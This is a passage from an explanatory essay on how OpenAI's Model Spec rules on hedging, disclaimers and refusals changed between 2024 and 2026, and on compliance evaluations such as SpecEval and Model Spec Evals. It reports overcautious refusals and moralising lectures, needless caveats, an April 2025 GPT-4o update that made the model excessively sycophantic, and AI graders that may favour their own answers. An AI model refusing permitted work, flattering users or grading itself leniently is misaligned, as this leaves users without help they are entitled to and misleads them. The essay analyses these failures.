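OpenAI has revised its Model Spec repeatedly since the first draft of May 2024, most recently in August 2026, which makes it the best public record of a developer rewriting its own rules. The table covers three of the habits discussed so far. It draws on the first draft, clauses of the April 2025 version that *SpecEval* quotes, the list of rules in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, and changes recorded in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

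| Habit | First draft, May 2024 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | A confident right answer beats a hedged right answer | 2025: the advice on uncertainty has the lowest level of authority. August 2026: a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits |
| Disclaimers | Keep them concise, and recommend a professional where appropriate | April 2025: in dangerous situations, admit a lack of expertise |
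| Refusals | One sentence, never preachy | April 2025: usually one sentence with a brief apology. September 2025: "safe completion" |

The clause on refusals changed most. The one-sentence refusal resembles the seven-point reply in the experiment by Mu and colleagues, where annotators took off a point for an explanation. Under safe completion, the model tries to give whatever help it safely can, and OpenAI expected this to make answers near a safety limit more helpful and transparent. Explaining a refusal can now count in its favour. OpenAI had therefore asked for curt refusals and later decided against them, at least in its public text.

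Models' behaviour before the change supports this. In *SpecEval*'s tests, GPT models did well on the old refusal clause, while most other models did poorly. Claude models followed OpenAI's Spec better overall, but failed this clause because they wrote long refusals with comments that could seem judgmental. Anthropic had wanted refusals with reasons since 2022, while OpenAI had wanted short ones, and each company got roughly the style it had asked for. The two companies also differ in their data, raters and methods, so the wording of their instructions may explain only part of the difference.

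GPT models were also better at avoiding judgmental refusals, which *SpecEval* suggests may be due to OpenAI's new emphasis on intellectual freedom. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI had promised that people could explore and debate ideas with its models "without arbitrary restrictions". According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), if a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, a reply that first demands an ethical justification violates the Spec. That standard would have ruled out many of Llama 2's lectures.

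OpenAI still wanted some of the habits under certain conditions. In the 2024 draft, OpenAI told the model to have no personal opinions and, if pressed to pick a side, to remind users that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect the developer's view. It made Markdown formatting and a "chatty" style the default in conversations. It also addressed the hotline problem by asking for crisis resources, ideally ones suited to the user's location.

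### How sure must a model be to drop the hedge?

For questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, the 2024 draft ranks answers in the same order as *One Bias After Another*, and places "no answer" between a hedged right answer and a hedged wrong one. This fixes the apparent fault in the humility instruction. The ranking is easy to apply once someone knows the right answer.

A model has to choose beforehand, and for that an order isn't enough. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 2 points, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0 and a hedged wrong answer −1, while a confident wrong answer costs c points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are

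confident answer: 2p − c(1 − p)

hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

no answer: 0

Hedging is better than silence when p is above 50%. Confidence is better than hedging when c(1 − p) is less than 1, or equivalently, when p is above 1 − 1/c.

| Cost of a confident wrong answer (c) | When hedging is the best choice |
|---|---|
| 2 | Never |
| 4 | p between 50% and 75% |
| 10 | p between 50% and 90% |

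In the first row the five outcomes are equally far apart, and a model that maximises its score never needs to hedge. It either answers confidently or declines to answer. The same ranking can therefore justify a blunt model or a cautious one, depending on numbers that the draft doesn't give and that somebody has to choose during training. OpenAI did ask for more careful hedging where a wrong answer could cause major harm, which amounts to raising c for those questions.

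### A disclaimer instead of first aid

Rewriting the instructions can also introduce flaws. Under the April 2025 Spec's clause on imminent danger, the model should avoid advice that could injure someone if it is wrong. It should offer a disclaimer about its lack of training, suggest safety precautions and give only generic advice.

*SpecEval* tested how models handled such emergencies. In one case, the models explained how to perform CPR, and AI judges marked all of them non-compliant for it, even though two had included a disclaimer. The researchers thought the judges had followed the narrow wording and missed its purpose, which was to prevent harm, and they blamed the wording for the low scores.

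A model trained with that clause and those judges would learn to give more disclaimers and less first aid. Human raters might have asked what the rule was for. An AI grader that applies a badly worded rule literally will consistently reward the flaw it produces, as a very conscientious human rater would.

The decline in medical disclaimers mentioned earlier seems to go beyond OpenAI's written instructions. The 2024 draft called for short disclaimers and, where appropriate, advice to see a professional. A model that leaves out a warning a patient needs isn't following that instruction, so the cause is more likely training or other rules.

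### Who applies the rules

The documents discussed here reach the model in different ways, and only one of them was written partly for human raters.

| Document | Who was meant to apply it | How it affects the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 principles | An AI grader | The grader's choices train the reward model |
| Kimi K2's rubrics | A critic model | The critic's verdicts reward answers in training |
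| Model Spec, May 2024 | Researchers and human raters | OpenAI had not yet used this version in training |
| Model Spec, 2026 | Mainly people who want to understand or debate OpenAI's choices | OpenAI trains towards it by several methods |

When OpenAI released the 2024 draft, it said it was working on ways for models to learn from the Spec directly. Two years later, it described the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that the Spec sets out the behaviour OpenAI wants but leaves out most of how OpenAI produces it. Hedging, refusals and personality may each need a different method. Readers therefore can't tell from a new clause in the Spec whether any rater's instructions changed, or whether human raters were involved at all.

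### Did the models follow the new text?

*SpecEval* audits how closely models follow the rules their developers publish. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 2,360 test prompts, 20 for each statement in three sets of rules, and used language models to judge the answers.

| Model | Rules | Answers that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's constitution of 2023 | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025 | 74% |
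| Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, 2022 | 64% |

The introduction to *SpecEval* gives GPT-4.1's score as 79%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Gemini's score is hard to interpret because Google published those rules for a different, older model. The tests deliberately included prompts on which models were likely to fail, so the rates for ordinary conversations are probably higher.

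Newer models did not always follow the rules better. GPT-4.1 complied less often than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If clearly written rules were enough to ensure compliance, each new model should have followed them at least as closely as the last.

OpenAI's own tests of later models had more favourable results. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts about everyday situations, covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score over five attempts was 6 or 7.

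| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Part of the rise comes from measuring old models against new rules, as Guo and Wolfe acknowledge. A GPT-4o that refused in one sentence, as the Spec of its time required, could fail a test based on safe completion. GPT-5 Thinking was also both the grader and the model with the highest score. *SpecEval* found that two of its three judges slightly preferred their own answers under their own developers' rules, and GPT-5 Thinking could have a similar bias. A total over 225 points also can't show whether needless caveats or refusals became rarer.

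Guo and Wolfe's method for checking their test is also relevant to rater guidelines. They wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared the labels with the grader's verdicts. When a label and a verdict disagreed, they checked whether the mistake was in the rubric, the grader's reading of it, or the human label. Counting those mistakes for hedging and disclaimers alone would come close to sorting these flaws by origin.

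OpenAI's evidence on the habits themselves is mostly descriptive. According to the *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in March 2026 in response to user feedback. The first Spec had called for concise disclaimers almost two years earlier, so the written instruction alone had not got rid of unnecessary caveats. OpenAI promised that a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant would produce fewer answers that were too long or had too many bullet points. The notes give no rates, so they don't show how common the habits were before the updates or how common they still are.

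New stock phrases had also appeared. Two weeks after launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated it to use fewer teasers such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The 2024 draft had encouraged models to ask whether users would like more detail, and "If you want…" looks like an exaggerated version of that. Nothing in the draft resembles "You'll never believe…", so that phrase probably came from somewhere else in training.

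### When the text follows the model

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version, can teach something the Spec rules out, can't cover every situation, and can generalise in unintended ways. *SpecEval* recounts a case from April 2025 in which a clear rule failed. The Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic after OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Those users were voting according to their own taste, with no guideline to follow or misread.

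A model's behaviour can also change the text. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and when training produces behaviour that doesn't match, the company may adjust either the behaviour or the document. OpenAI used to include a clause instructing models to show their work before answering hard calculations. Newer models learned to do this through reinforcement learning without being told, and in August 2026 OpenAI removed guidance that only its older kind of model had needed. Someone comparing the two versions might think that OpenAI no longer wanted models to show their work.

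If a guideline clause and a model's habit change in the same year, the clause may have caused the change in habit, or it may have recorded a change that was already under way. Training one model twice on the same prompts, with a single clause reworded between the runs, would give better evidence. AI graders make this much cheaper than with human raters, because a computer can relabel every pair overnight. Bai and colleagues gave this saving as one of their reasons for using an AI grader, but they never reported how often, before and after the rewrite, their models told people that they were valued.
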